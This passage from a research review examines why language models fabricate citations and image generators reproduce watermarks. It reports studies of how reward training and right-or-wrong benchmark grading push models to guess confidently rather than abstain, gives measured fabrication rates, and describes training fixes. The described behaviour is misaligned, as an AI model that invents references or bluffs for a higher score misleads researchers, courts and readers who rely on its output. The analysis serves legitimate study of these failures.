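Even a mild preference could change a model's behaviour a great deal, because training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model that does this best follows the rule

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e<sup>r/λ</sup>

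where *r* is the answer's reward and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model adds references to 10% of its answers when nobody has asked for them, and the reward model gives those answers an extra 0.209, the coefficient from Search Arena. If *λ* is 1, the share of answers with references rises to only 12%. If *λ* is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by e<sup>2.09</sup>, or about 8, and the share rises to 47%.

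This calculation assumes that the answers are otherwise equally good and that training reaches the best possible result. The direction of the effect also depends on the reward, so a reward model that penalizes high citation counts, as Skywork does, would train a model to cite less.

Qwen3-30B's base and instruction-tuned versions differ little in accuracy, which counts against the idea that post-training makes references less accurate. But post-training could still increase the number of false references by making a model cite more often. If the share of answers with references rises from 10% to 47% and half the references are false both before and after, readers will see nearly five times as many false ones.

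Other before-and-after evidence is indirect because it does not concern references. Kalai and colleagues note that several kinds of preference training have reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

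*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding length and confidence pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. Nobody seems to have tested this theoretical claim for references by training two versions of a model, one with a reward that favours citations and one with a reward that doesn't, and counting the references each adds unprompted. The third premise is plausible but remains the weakest part of the hypothesis.

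### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Post-training could encourage false references even if no judge preferred citations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models makes guessing the best policy. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while declining scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so declining never improves a model's expected score.

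Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) · L

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). The table applies this to the 10% guess.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed for a guess to pay | Expected score of a 10% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any above 0% | +0.1 |
| 1/9 | Above 10% | 0 |
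| 1 | Above 50% | −0.8 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2.6 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −8.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but graders following its instructions might still rank "I don't know" below an answer of fair quality that contained fabrications. Several benchmarks used language models as graders, which may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

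*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first.

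The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
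| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The remedy removed at least a third of each model's errors, and about two-thirds for three of them. But it lowered accuracy every time, so a developer judging it by accuracy alone would reject it. With a one-point penalty, it improved every model's score.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks shape models, even though they do not train them, because developers use the scores throughout development to choose data, designs and training methods. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but they did not measure the effect. They also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Developers evidently value more than accuracy, since GPT-5-mini sometimes declines to answer.

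Kalai and colleagues argue that better models with web search won't eliminate the problem. Some questions have no available answer however capable the model is, they write, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

Choosing the penalty is harder. A wrong date in a quiz does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift, so no single penalty suits both. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that the model can adjust. When they did this, the four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of three or nine points, all of them would still have scored better by declining every question. The researchers concede that users rarely state a penalty, so performance on such tests may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

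None of the ten benchmarks tests citing papers, so grading can explain invented references only if a habit of guessing learned on exam questions extends to bibliographies. This seems likely, since both tasks involve producing a specific detail from weak memory, but it is an assumption. Training with rewards that favour abstaining is a more direct test of whether the incentive affects the habit.

### When the prompt demands citations

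A user's request can also remove the option of declining to cite. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions, then checked the references against research catalogues. Invalid or inconsistent references were more common when the instructions demanded citations more strictly. Without such demands, unsupported claims in the text were the more common fault.

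Part of this is almost automatic, because a document without references can't contain a false one. It is less clear why a stricter demand would make a larger share of the references false, and 36 documents, an average of nine per system, are too few to tell the possible reasons apart.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, ran a larger experiment that varied what the prompts asked for. They gave four models without web search the same 144 questions under several sets of instructions, which produced 17,443 references. The table shows the share that their software could match to a real paper. The standard condition asked for five references. The date limit condition required papers from a stated period, typically the five years up to 2025. The survey condition asked for eight references, organised by approach.

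| Model | Standard | Date limit | Survey | Both, plus a non-disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The non-disclosure rule, which barred the model from claiming access to documents from its training, had little effect by itself. Some references without a match are real. In a manual check of 35 references that the software had classed as uncertain, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained uncertain.

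Because the questions stayed the same, the differences show that a demand can cause false references. The date limit increased them the most, even though the dates given were almost always right, with at most 2.7% of references falling outside the period. This fits the evidence on exposure, since a limit to recent work rules out many of the older, much-cited papers that models reproduce most accurately.

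Asking for more references had no consistent effect. Claude's share of real papers rose, GPT-4o's change could have been chance, and the two small open models got worse. Claude may have memorized enough papers well to fill a longer list, while the small models may have run out. The survey instructions also changed the kind of text the model had to write, so the number of references may not be the only cause. Because every condition asked for references, the experiment does not show how many false ones the models would have added without being asked.

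Such demands can produce false references without any reward for looking well sourced, but post-training may make models more likely to comply. IFEval, one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, uses software to check whether an answer follows instructions such as a required length. If a developer scored requests for references the same way, a model asked for five papers would pass if it invented all five and fail if it listed only three real ones.

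## How often false references occur

A rate of false references means little unless the reader knows which set of answers, references or papers the researchers divided by. Rates of watermarks and of Whisper's invented text likewise depend on which images or recordings are counted. Watermarks were absent from Stability's test images but common in some users' pictures, and Whisper invents text much less often when people are talking.

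A model's rate of false references depends on whether refusals are counted. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to supply references missing from biomedical texts. It invented a reference in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, so 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented. The higher rate applies to a reader who has been given a reference by the model.

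Researchers find far higher rates of false references when they prompt models for references than in real-world use. The rates also depend on whether researchers count only invented references or include corrupted ones.

### When researchers ask for references

Naser (2026) tested ten commercial models without web search in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, using 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The models returned 69,557 references, and software found no match for 41.7% of them. This rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the four fields, it was lowest in artificial intelligence (26.6%) and highest in structural engineering (50.1%), whose papers appear less often on the open web.

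Many of the unmatched references were probably real. The software compared each one with catalogue records and calculated

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

where each measure runs from 0 to 1. It accepted a reference with a score of at least 80. The last column below converts the published shares into shares of all 69,557 references.

| Best score | Naser's label | Share of unmatched references | Share of all references |
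|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probably real | 58.3% | 24.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% | 12.9% |
| 30–49 | Distant resemblance | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Below 30 | Outright invention | 6.0% | 2.5% |

A second model with web search checked samples from these groups. It found that 71 of 75 references from the top row were real, but only 8 of 75 from the other rows were. By that measure, about 17% of all the references were to papers that could not be found. This is well below the headline 41.7% but far above the 2.5% in the bottom row.

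Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers and seldom invent them. The scores are weak evidence for this, because an invented title can easily resemble a real one. An invented title that shares half its words with the title of some paper from the same year scores 50 and counts as a near miss. The software also accepts some badly corrupted references, because an exact title with the right year scores 80 even if every author is wrong.

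The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both the 74.1% for prompts asking for recent papers and the 55.0% for prompts asking for influential ones, probably because only some of the prompts tested recall. Others gave the model a list of papers and asked it to pick five. Under the study's design, each model answered 606 prompts asking for at least eight papers from memory and another 606 asking for five from a list. That makes 7,878 references, close to the actual totals for several models. If nearly all the references copied from the lists were real, they lowered the overall rate considerably, and the share of untraceable papers among references recalled from memory was nearer 28% than 17%.

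The supplied lists also make Naser's most practical result harder to interpret. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Agreement between models is probably a useful sign that a paper exists, since they are unlikely to invent the same title independently. But models choosing from the same list would agree on real papers even if they remembered none of them.

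Naser also included a control condition in which the prompt told the models "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references". The ten models gave 3,030 answers on the same topics, and the software found no references in any of them. This shows that models can follow an instruction to leave references out. Naser infers that requests cause invented references and that models have no tendency to produce them spontaneously, but measuring how often models add references unasked would require a prompt that doesn't mention them.

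Older rates are now mainly of historical interest. Naser cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Newer models are not always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an unmatched rate of 56.8%, compared with 48.8% for Haiku 3.5. Naser left out the largest models and those built for long reasoning, so these results do not describe the best systems available.

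Topaz and colleagues included several of those among the 26 models they tested. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked each model to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The average is a poor guide to any particular model, because the set ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 to the very small Ministral 3B, whose rate was 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses were correct in every field checked.

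The passages may have made the task unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the reference the researchers removed was itself invented, so there may have been no real paper that fitted. The researchers still asked for "the missing reference". When Mobini and colleagues let GPT-5.5 choose the papers itself, at most 12.4% of its references had no close match.

Among references in the biomedical test that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had a correct author list. The incorrect lists usually had the right first author and invented co-authors. This supports the idea that authors came last in Chen and colleagues' study of nine open models because the study scored each list as a whole. These errors also mean that counting only invented references can hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude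 Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but 54.6% of Opus's responses were correct in every field, compared with 19.9% of Sonnet's.

### Models that can search the web

Web search greatly reduces the number of invented references, but the rate of false references still depends on whether researchers count corrupted ones. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, asked three search-enabled systems from mid-2025 for literature on eight research projects. They checked the 641 references that human experts had not found. Only 22 (3%) were invented, but 408 (64%) were corrupted, most often in the first author's name.

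In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted web links instead. They classed a link as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran a small informal test of Consensus and Undermind, two search tools for academic papers.

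| System | Invented | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 13.3% | 11,309 links | Rao and colleagues |
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 4,121 links | Rao and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 641 links | Rao and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.9% | 306 references | Hell and colleagues |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.5% | 196 references | Hell and colleagues |
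| ChatGPT Deep Research | 0% | 139 references | Hell and colleagues |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 (July 2026) | 0% | 40 references | Hell and colleagues |
| Consensus and Undermind | 0% | 100 references | Tay |

OpenAI's deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, produced some false links but no invented papers. A reference can name a real paper and still give a web address that never existed. The rates of false links are approximate, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented.

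Even a low rate of invented links can leave many in one document. Gemini's deep research mode gave an average of 113 links per question, of which 13.3% were invented, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's gave an average of 41, of which one or two were invented.

The zeros in the table come from small samples. If the references are independent, the true rate of invented references could be as high as 7% when none are found among 40, and as high as 3% when none are found among 100. The test of ChatGPT Pro 5.5 also covered only one project, but all 40 references were correct in every field, and no mid-2025 system came close to that.

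A November 2026 test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), had a similar result. AI tools ran five scored searches, and every article they named existed. In one search that the researchers excluded from scoring, Google's NotebookLM returned a nonexistent article with an identifier belonging to an unrelated paper. Two of the search reports gave real articles the wrong titles, so corrupted references persist even where invented ones have become rare.

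### Unmatched references in four archives

To measure how often invented references occur in practice, researchers have to find them among millions of real ones that contain ordinary mistakes. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), examines 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. (Zhao, Tang and Qian are a different team.) Its method measures how far the share of unmatched references has risen above its level before language models came into wide use, but doesn't identify which individual references are false.

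The software looked up each title in two large research catalogues and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as websites, and corrected titles the software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers searched for these in Google Scholar and counted those that still had no match.

Some of the remaining references were real works that the catalogues had missed, as in 2020. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues used a regression to estimate the excess over the earlier level and treated it as the rate of invented references. For example, if 0.5% of references were unmatched before and 0.8% are now, the excess is 0.3%.

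| Archive | Main contents | References examined | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science and law | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 19.2 million, from a 10% sample of papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

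An estimated 146,932 invented references appeared in the four archives in 2025. The data stop in August, so this total assumes that the trends continued to the end of the year.

Language models are the most likely cause, although the method cannot trace any single reference to one. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate was higher where abstracts showed more signs of machine-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship held across individual papers. Other changes after 2022 could account for part of the excess. For instance, authors may cite more work that is too new to appear in catalogues.

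Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It checks only titles, so it misses a real title with invented authors. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar lists several papers that cite it, even if nobody can find the work itself. An invented reference that spreads from one bibliography to another can therefore count as real. Zhao and colleagues found that entries known only from other papers' reference lists have become much more common since 2024.

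Most of the increase came from papers with a few unmatched references among many good ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. One would expect this pattern if authors took some references from a chatbot and the rest from their own reading.

Papers with false references tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and on SSRN 73% fewer. Papers by small teams had higher rates of false references than those by large teams.

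Invented references, by contrast, mainly credit established researchers. Their names were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match anyone with a publication record, but those that did match belonged to people with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references. This fits the evidence that models best recall the names that appear most often in their training data. There was also some evidence of a bias towards men, with the share of male names 6.4 percentage points higher in invented references than in real ones.

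### How many survive review

Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass moderation. Among the 30,981 rejected manuscripts they had access to, the rate of invented references reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. The 78.8% also depends on arXiv's overall acceptance rate. If moderators accepted 90% of submissions regardless of whether the references were real, about 90% of the invented references would get through.

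Journals removed even fewer unmatched references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had such references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the references were still there. Some may be real works missing from the catalogues, which editors would have been right to keep. The figure also excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure how often review stops a bad paper.

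Correction after publication is even rarer. Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical journals and found 2,810 papers with invented references (*The Lancet*, May 2026). Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of them, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. arXiv has since become stricter, and Tay reports that authors now face a one-year ban if a paper clearly shows they did not check a model's output.

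### Why two audits of one archive differ sixtyfold

The *Lancet* audit also used PubMed Central but found a far lower rate of invented references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the audit found 4,046 among 97.1 million references checked. That is 0.004%, or one in 24,000, compared with the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated. The *Lancet* audit's total for more than three years is about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025 alone.

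Part of the gap comes from the period the *Lancet* audit covered, January 2023 to February 2026, which includes many papers from before the rise. The audit found about 16 invented references per 10,000 papers over the whole period, but 51.3 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checkable references per paper, the rate for that quarter was about 0.013% of references. Using that rate shrinks the gap from roughly sixtyfold to twentyfold.

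Much of the rest probably comes from which references the audit could check. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, a number PubMed gives each paper it lists. These made up 23% of the 125.6 million references collected (HealthDay, 2026). A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number, either because a model supplied it or because a publisher's software matched the reference wrongly.

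The excluded references could plausibly account for the difference. If 0.27% of all references were invented and every one of them lacked an identifier, the rate among the excluded 23% would be 1.2%, which is high but still below the rate on SSRN.

The audits also define an invented reference differently. The *Lancet* team's software compared each reference with the record for its identifier. If the two differed, it applied several filters and then searched four databases for the title. It classed the reference as invented only if no database had the title, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong. In a validation sample, 91% of the references classed as invented were invented. The team did not measure how many invented references the filters missed. Zhao and colleagues counted everything above the earlier level, which catches more but includes references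 that nobody has individually confirmed to be false.

Failed matches are poor evidence of fabrication without such a baseline or a manual check. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 5,514 references in surveys of AI research and found no match for 939. Text extraction errors explained 78.5% of these failures, and broken identifiers explained another 16.4%. The remaining 5.1%, about 0.9% of all references, resembled no known work.

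The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true rate for 2025. Both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

### Leading conferences and the courts

The rate of false references looks more alarming per paper than per reference. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked papers accepted by four leading conferences on machine learning and computer security in *Phantom References*. Usually less than 1% of references were false, but in 2025 about one in 20 papers at two of the conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two false references.

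Another check of NeurIPS 2025 gave a much lower figure. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the AI detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. The figures differ partly because Russinovich and colleagues also counted corrupted references, in which a real paper had a substantially wrong author list, although they ignored smaller faults such as a wrong year.

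False alarms may account for more of the reported one in 20. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker, the program Russinovich's team built, on 104 references from three documents. It caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Russinovich's team must have had far fewer false alarms, since they flagged under 1% of references and checked doubtful cases again by web search. Even so, if a program wrongly flags 0.5% of good references, about 2.6% of papers with 50 references will have at least two false alarms, which is about half the reported rate.

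Smaller conferences have the problem too. *Testing Our Foundations* manually confirmed 30 invented references in 14 computing-education papers from 2025 and 2026. Most were at SIGCSE TS 2026, where 2.3% of papers had at least one.

By May 2026, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had identified more than 1,000 court filings with false citations by combining their own search with other trackers, as they report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Both lawyers and people representing themselves had submitted these filings, and the numbers in both groups were growing. Nobody knows how many filings have been checked, so the count cannot show what share of filings are affected. The count also depends on a judge or an opponent looking up the cited case, which is more likely in a contested dispute.

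The count probably also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents on several kinds of false legal citation. Nearly all the agents found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases, but none could reliably detect a wrong page number, partly because many page numbers are available only in paid databases.

### From tens of per cent to below two

An elicited rate of 30% and a field rate of 0.3% can both be right, because most references in published papers do not come from a model's memory. The relationship is roughly

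field rate = *m* × *h* × *k*

where *m* is the share of all references that authors take from a model, *h* is the share of those that are invented, and *k* is the share of invented ones that authors fail to remove. All the figures below are invented.

| Situation | From a model (*m*) | Invented (*h*) | Left in (*k*) | Field rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few authors use a model without search | 2% | 30% | 50% | 0.30% |
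| Many authors use a model with search | 20% | 3% | 50% | 0.30% |
| More authors use a somewhat better model | 6% | 15% | 50% | 0.45% |

The first two rows give the same field rate, so an audit of published papers cannot measure how accurate the models are. In the third row, the model invents references half as often as in the first, but the field rate rises because three times as many references come from it. A similar growth in use may explain why the rate kept rising through 2025 while models improved.

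Few studies measure *m* or *k* directly. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of machine-assisted writing. But an author can ask a model to polish a paragraph without taking any references from it, so *m* is probably much lower. For *k*, Tay reports a *GhostCite* survey in which 41.5% of 97 researchers said they copied reference entries without checking them. Those entries could have come from any source, including ordinary catalogues.

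*GhostCite* also checked 56,381 published papers from leading AI and security venues, which together contained about 2.2 million references. It found invalid or fabricated references in 1.07% of the papers, or about 600. If each of those papers had only one such reference, the rate per reference would be about 0.03%. When models generated references on request, the same study found a rate of at least 14%, several hundred times higher.

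## Training methods that suppress false marks

Models produce false marks because their training data pair marks with certain kinds of content. Developers can remove the marked examples, label them as marked for the model, or change what the loss or the reward counts. Most of these methods only make marks rarer, but a few are meant to make the remaining marks accurate.

### Filtering out marked pictures

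A filter that catches 95% of 10 million watermarked images misses 500,000, far more than the 200 to 3,000 repetitions at which Carlini found memorised photographs. The table shows the same invented example with stricter filters, again assuming that all the missed images are news photos and that the collection also contains 4.5 million unmarked news photos.

| Share of marked images caught | Marked images left | Compared with 3,000 repetitions | News photos still marked |
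|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500,000 | 167 times as many | 10% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 33 times as many | 2.2% |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 3.3 times as many | 0.2% |
| 99.97% | 3,000 | Equal | 0.07% |
| 99.998% | 200 | One fifteenth | 0.004% |

The comparison is rough, because Carlini's range may not apply to watermarks. The last column matters more to users. A model that has seen a logo 3,000 times may be able to draw it, but if its outputs match its training data, the logo will appear on fewer than one in 1,000 of the news photos it generates. Filtering therefore reduces false watermarks long before the model loses the ability to draw them. This is consistent with the near-absence of watermarks from Stability AI's later models.

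If two filters each miss 5% of marked images and their errors are independent, using both would leave 25,000 of the 10 million marked images. In practice, more would remain, because both filters are likely to miss the same faint or cropped logos. Stricter filters also discard more clean images. If one image in 100 is marked and a filter wrongly rejects 1% of the clean ones, it discards nearly as many clean images as there are marked ones.

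ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, filtered the training data for its image generator Seedream 2.0 to remove pictures with watermarks, subtitles, other overlaid text or mosaic patterns. Such pictures made up about 35% of the original collection, according to *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025).

### Labelling the watermark

A developer can keep marked pictures in the training data, add the word "watermark" to their captions, and leave that word out of the prompt when generating new pictures. If half of the news photos are marked and all of them are labeled correctly, the model can learn to draw the watermark when the word is present and omit it otherwise.

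Several image generators have trained on labels of this kind from Danbooru, an online archive of anime-style art whose users tag watermarks, signatures and artists' names. SDXL's developers used a similar method for another fault, in which the model cut off people's heads because many pictures had been cropped during training. They gave the model the crop position of each training picture, then requested uncropped pictures. Nobody seems to have published a count of false watermarks with and without a watermark label.

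Labelling depends on a detector, just as filtering does. Suppose 500,000 of a million news photos are marked and a detector labels 95% of those. The unlabelled photos then consist of 500,000 clean ones and 25,000 marked ones, so a model that fits the data will draw a watermark on 4.8% of the news photos it generates without the label. Filtering with the same detector would leave the same 4.8%, but labelling lets the model still learn from the rest of each marked picture.

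### Labelling the source of a text

For text, the label usually names the source. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion weights on text that began with a label such as "Wikipedia" or the name of a Reddit forum. Many web pages began with their own address. The loss for each token was still cross-entropy, but the prediction now depended on the label *c* as well as the preceding tokens:

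−log p̂(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, c)

The label gave users control over the style of the text, including its marks of origin. Given an invented address on the entertainment site ETonline, dated 20 September 2018, CTRL wrote an "exclusive" about a celebrity sighting with a reporter's byline, a publication time and a "Getty Images" credit, though there was no photograph. Given an invented CNN address with the same date, it wrote an interview with George Clooney and gave the same publication time, 10:51 a.m.

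A source label thus makes false marks easier to request. It would reduce them only if the user chose a source whose texts rarely contain marks of origin.

Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse, to rank the sources most likely to contain a given sentence:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

For "Global warming is a lie", the method ranked a forum for simple explanations as the top source. Adding a full stop changed the top source to a forum for unpopular opinions. The method measures how much a sentence resembles each source's text, and the researchers warned against treating its results as a measure of truth.

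More recent work uses source labels mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of each document's website before the text for the first 90% of training. They excluded the address from the loss, so the model learned to use it but was not trained to write it. They left the addresses out of the last 10% of training because a model trained with them throughout did badly without them, scoring 28.8% on one set of difficult science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

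With this schedule, a model with 1.6 billion weights matched the average test score of an ordinarily trained model that had seen 50% more text. Labels in the prompt, including invented addresses, still influenced its output after training. On a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

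Neither team counted false attributions. The closest measure Gao and colleagues report is TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which the labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Ordinary training on the extra text reached 37.8%, and each result comes from a single training run, so this is weak evidence that source labels make a model more truthful. The loss also included bylines and references in the body of a document, so the model was still trained to reproduce them.

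Training with labels may also hurt performance when the prompt is short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages built from fixed grammar rules. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from short prompts, but with longer prompts they did as well as models trained without labels. It is unknown whether the same happens with references when the prompt is short, such as a request for five papers on a topic.

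### Training a model to name the document it learned from

False attributions are easier to measure when the model has to write the source's identifier itself. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gave each training document an identifier and taught the model to answer questions with the identifier of the document that supported the answer. It then tested the model on documents that were not in those question-and-answer examples. All the documents were artificial biographies.

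Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the idea to Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents that the models could not have seen before. They used each document's title as its identifier and compared two ways of teaching it:

- Passive indexing puts the title at the end of the document. The model could then cite passages it had learned word for word, but it rarely linked a paraphrased fact to the right title.
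- Active indexing adds questions and answers written by another model. Some name a title and ask for facts from that document, and others give facts and require the title.

Active indexing improved citations on every task for the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of the open model Qwen2.5. Precision, the share of citations that were right, rose by up to 30.2 percentage points. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 answered more questions correctly but cited less reliably, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough for accurate citation.

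This method can give a citation a real link to its source. If a fact had come from a different document, training would have tied it to that document's title, so a citation that relies on this link passes Lewis's test.

However, the results concern misattribution, not invention. Huang and colleagues let the models cite only titles from the collection, which made invented titles impossible with or without the training. For short answers, they also counted a citation to any document but the expected one as wrong, even if that document supported the answer. The method also requires a lot of added text. Citations were still improving when the added text reached 16 times the size of the original collection, and no developer is likely to expand the training data of a large commercial model that much.

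### Leaving the mark out of the loss

For its next model, Seedream 3.0, ByteDance kept many of the pictures its old filter would have rejected but stopped rewarding the model for reproducing the marks on them. In terms of the noise-prediction loss, the change is

loss = Σ mᵢ · (predicted noiseᵢ − true noiseᵢ)²

where *i* runs over the parts of the picture, and *m*ᵢ is 0 inside a marked region and 1 everywhere else. Seedream 3.0 predicts a slightly different quantity from the noise, but the masking works in the same way. An error over a logo no longer raises the loss, so the model gains nothing by learning to draw it.

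ByteDance's team trained a detector on 15,000 pictures in which people had marked the defects. The detector draws a box around each defect. If the boxes cover less than 20% of the picture, the picture stays in the training set and the loss excludes the areas inside the boxes.

*Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* says that masking enlarged the effective training set by 21.7%. If that increase is measured against the 65% of pictures that the old filter kept, masking recovered about 14% of the whole collection, or two-fifths of what the filter had removed. The report's account of the method doesn't include how often either version of Seedream draws a watermark, so it is evidence that masking saves data but not that it reduces false marks.

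Like filtering, masking fails when the detector misses a mark, because the model is then trained to draw it. The model also has to learn from other pictures what belongs in the masked region. If half of the news photos have a logo in the centre, it can learn this from the other half. In WebVid-10M, where nearly every clip has Shutterstock's name on it, masking would leave little evidence of what lies underneath. Signed paintings could pose a similar problem if most of those in a collection are signed in the same corner.

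### Absorbing the watermark in a removable part

Developers who trained on WebVid-10M anyway needed a method that worked when almost every example was marked. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AnimateDiff*, wanted to add movement to Stable Diffusion without also teaching it the watermarks and blur of the stock clips. They trained in two steps:

1. They added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to Stable Diffusion and trained only the adapter on single frames from the videos. It learned what the frames looked like, including the watermark.
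2. They froze the adapter and the original model, added a new part for movement, and trained only that part on whole clips.

By the second step, the adapter already accounted for much of the watermark. The part for movement could therefore reduce the loss very little by learning the watermark again. When generating, the researchers removed the adapter, which they could do gradually because of the way it enters the calculation:

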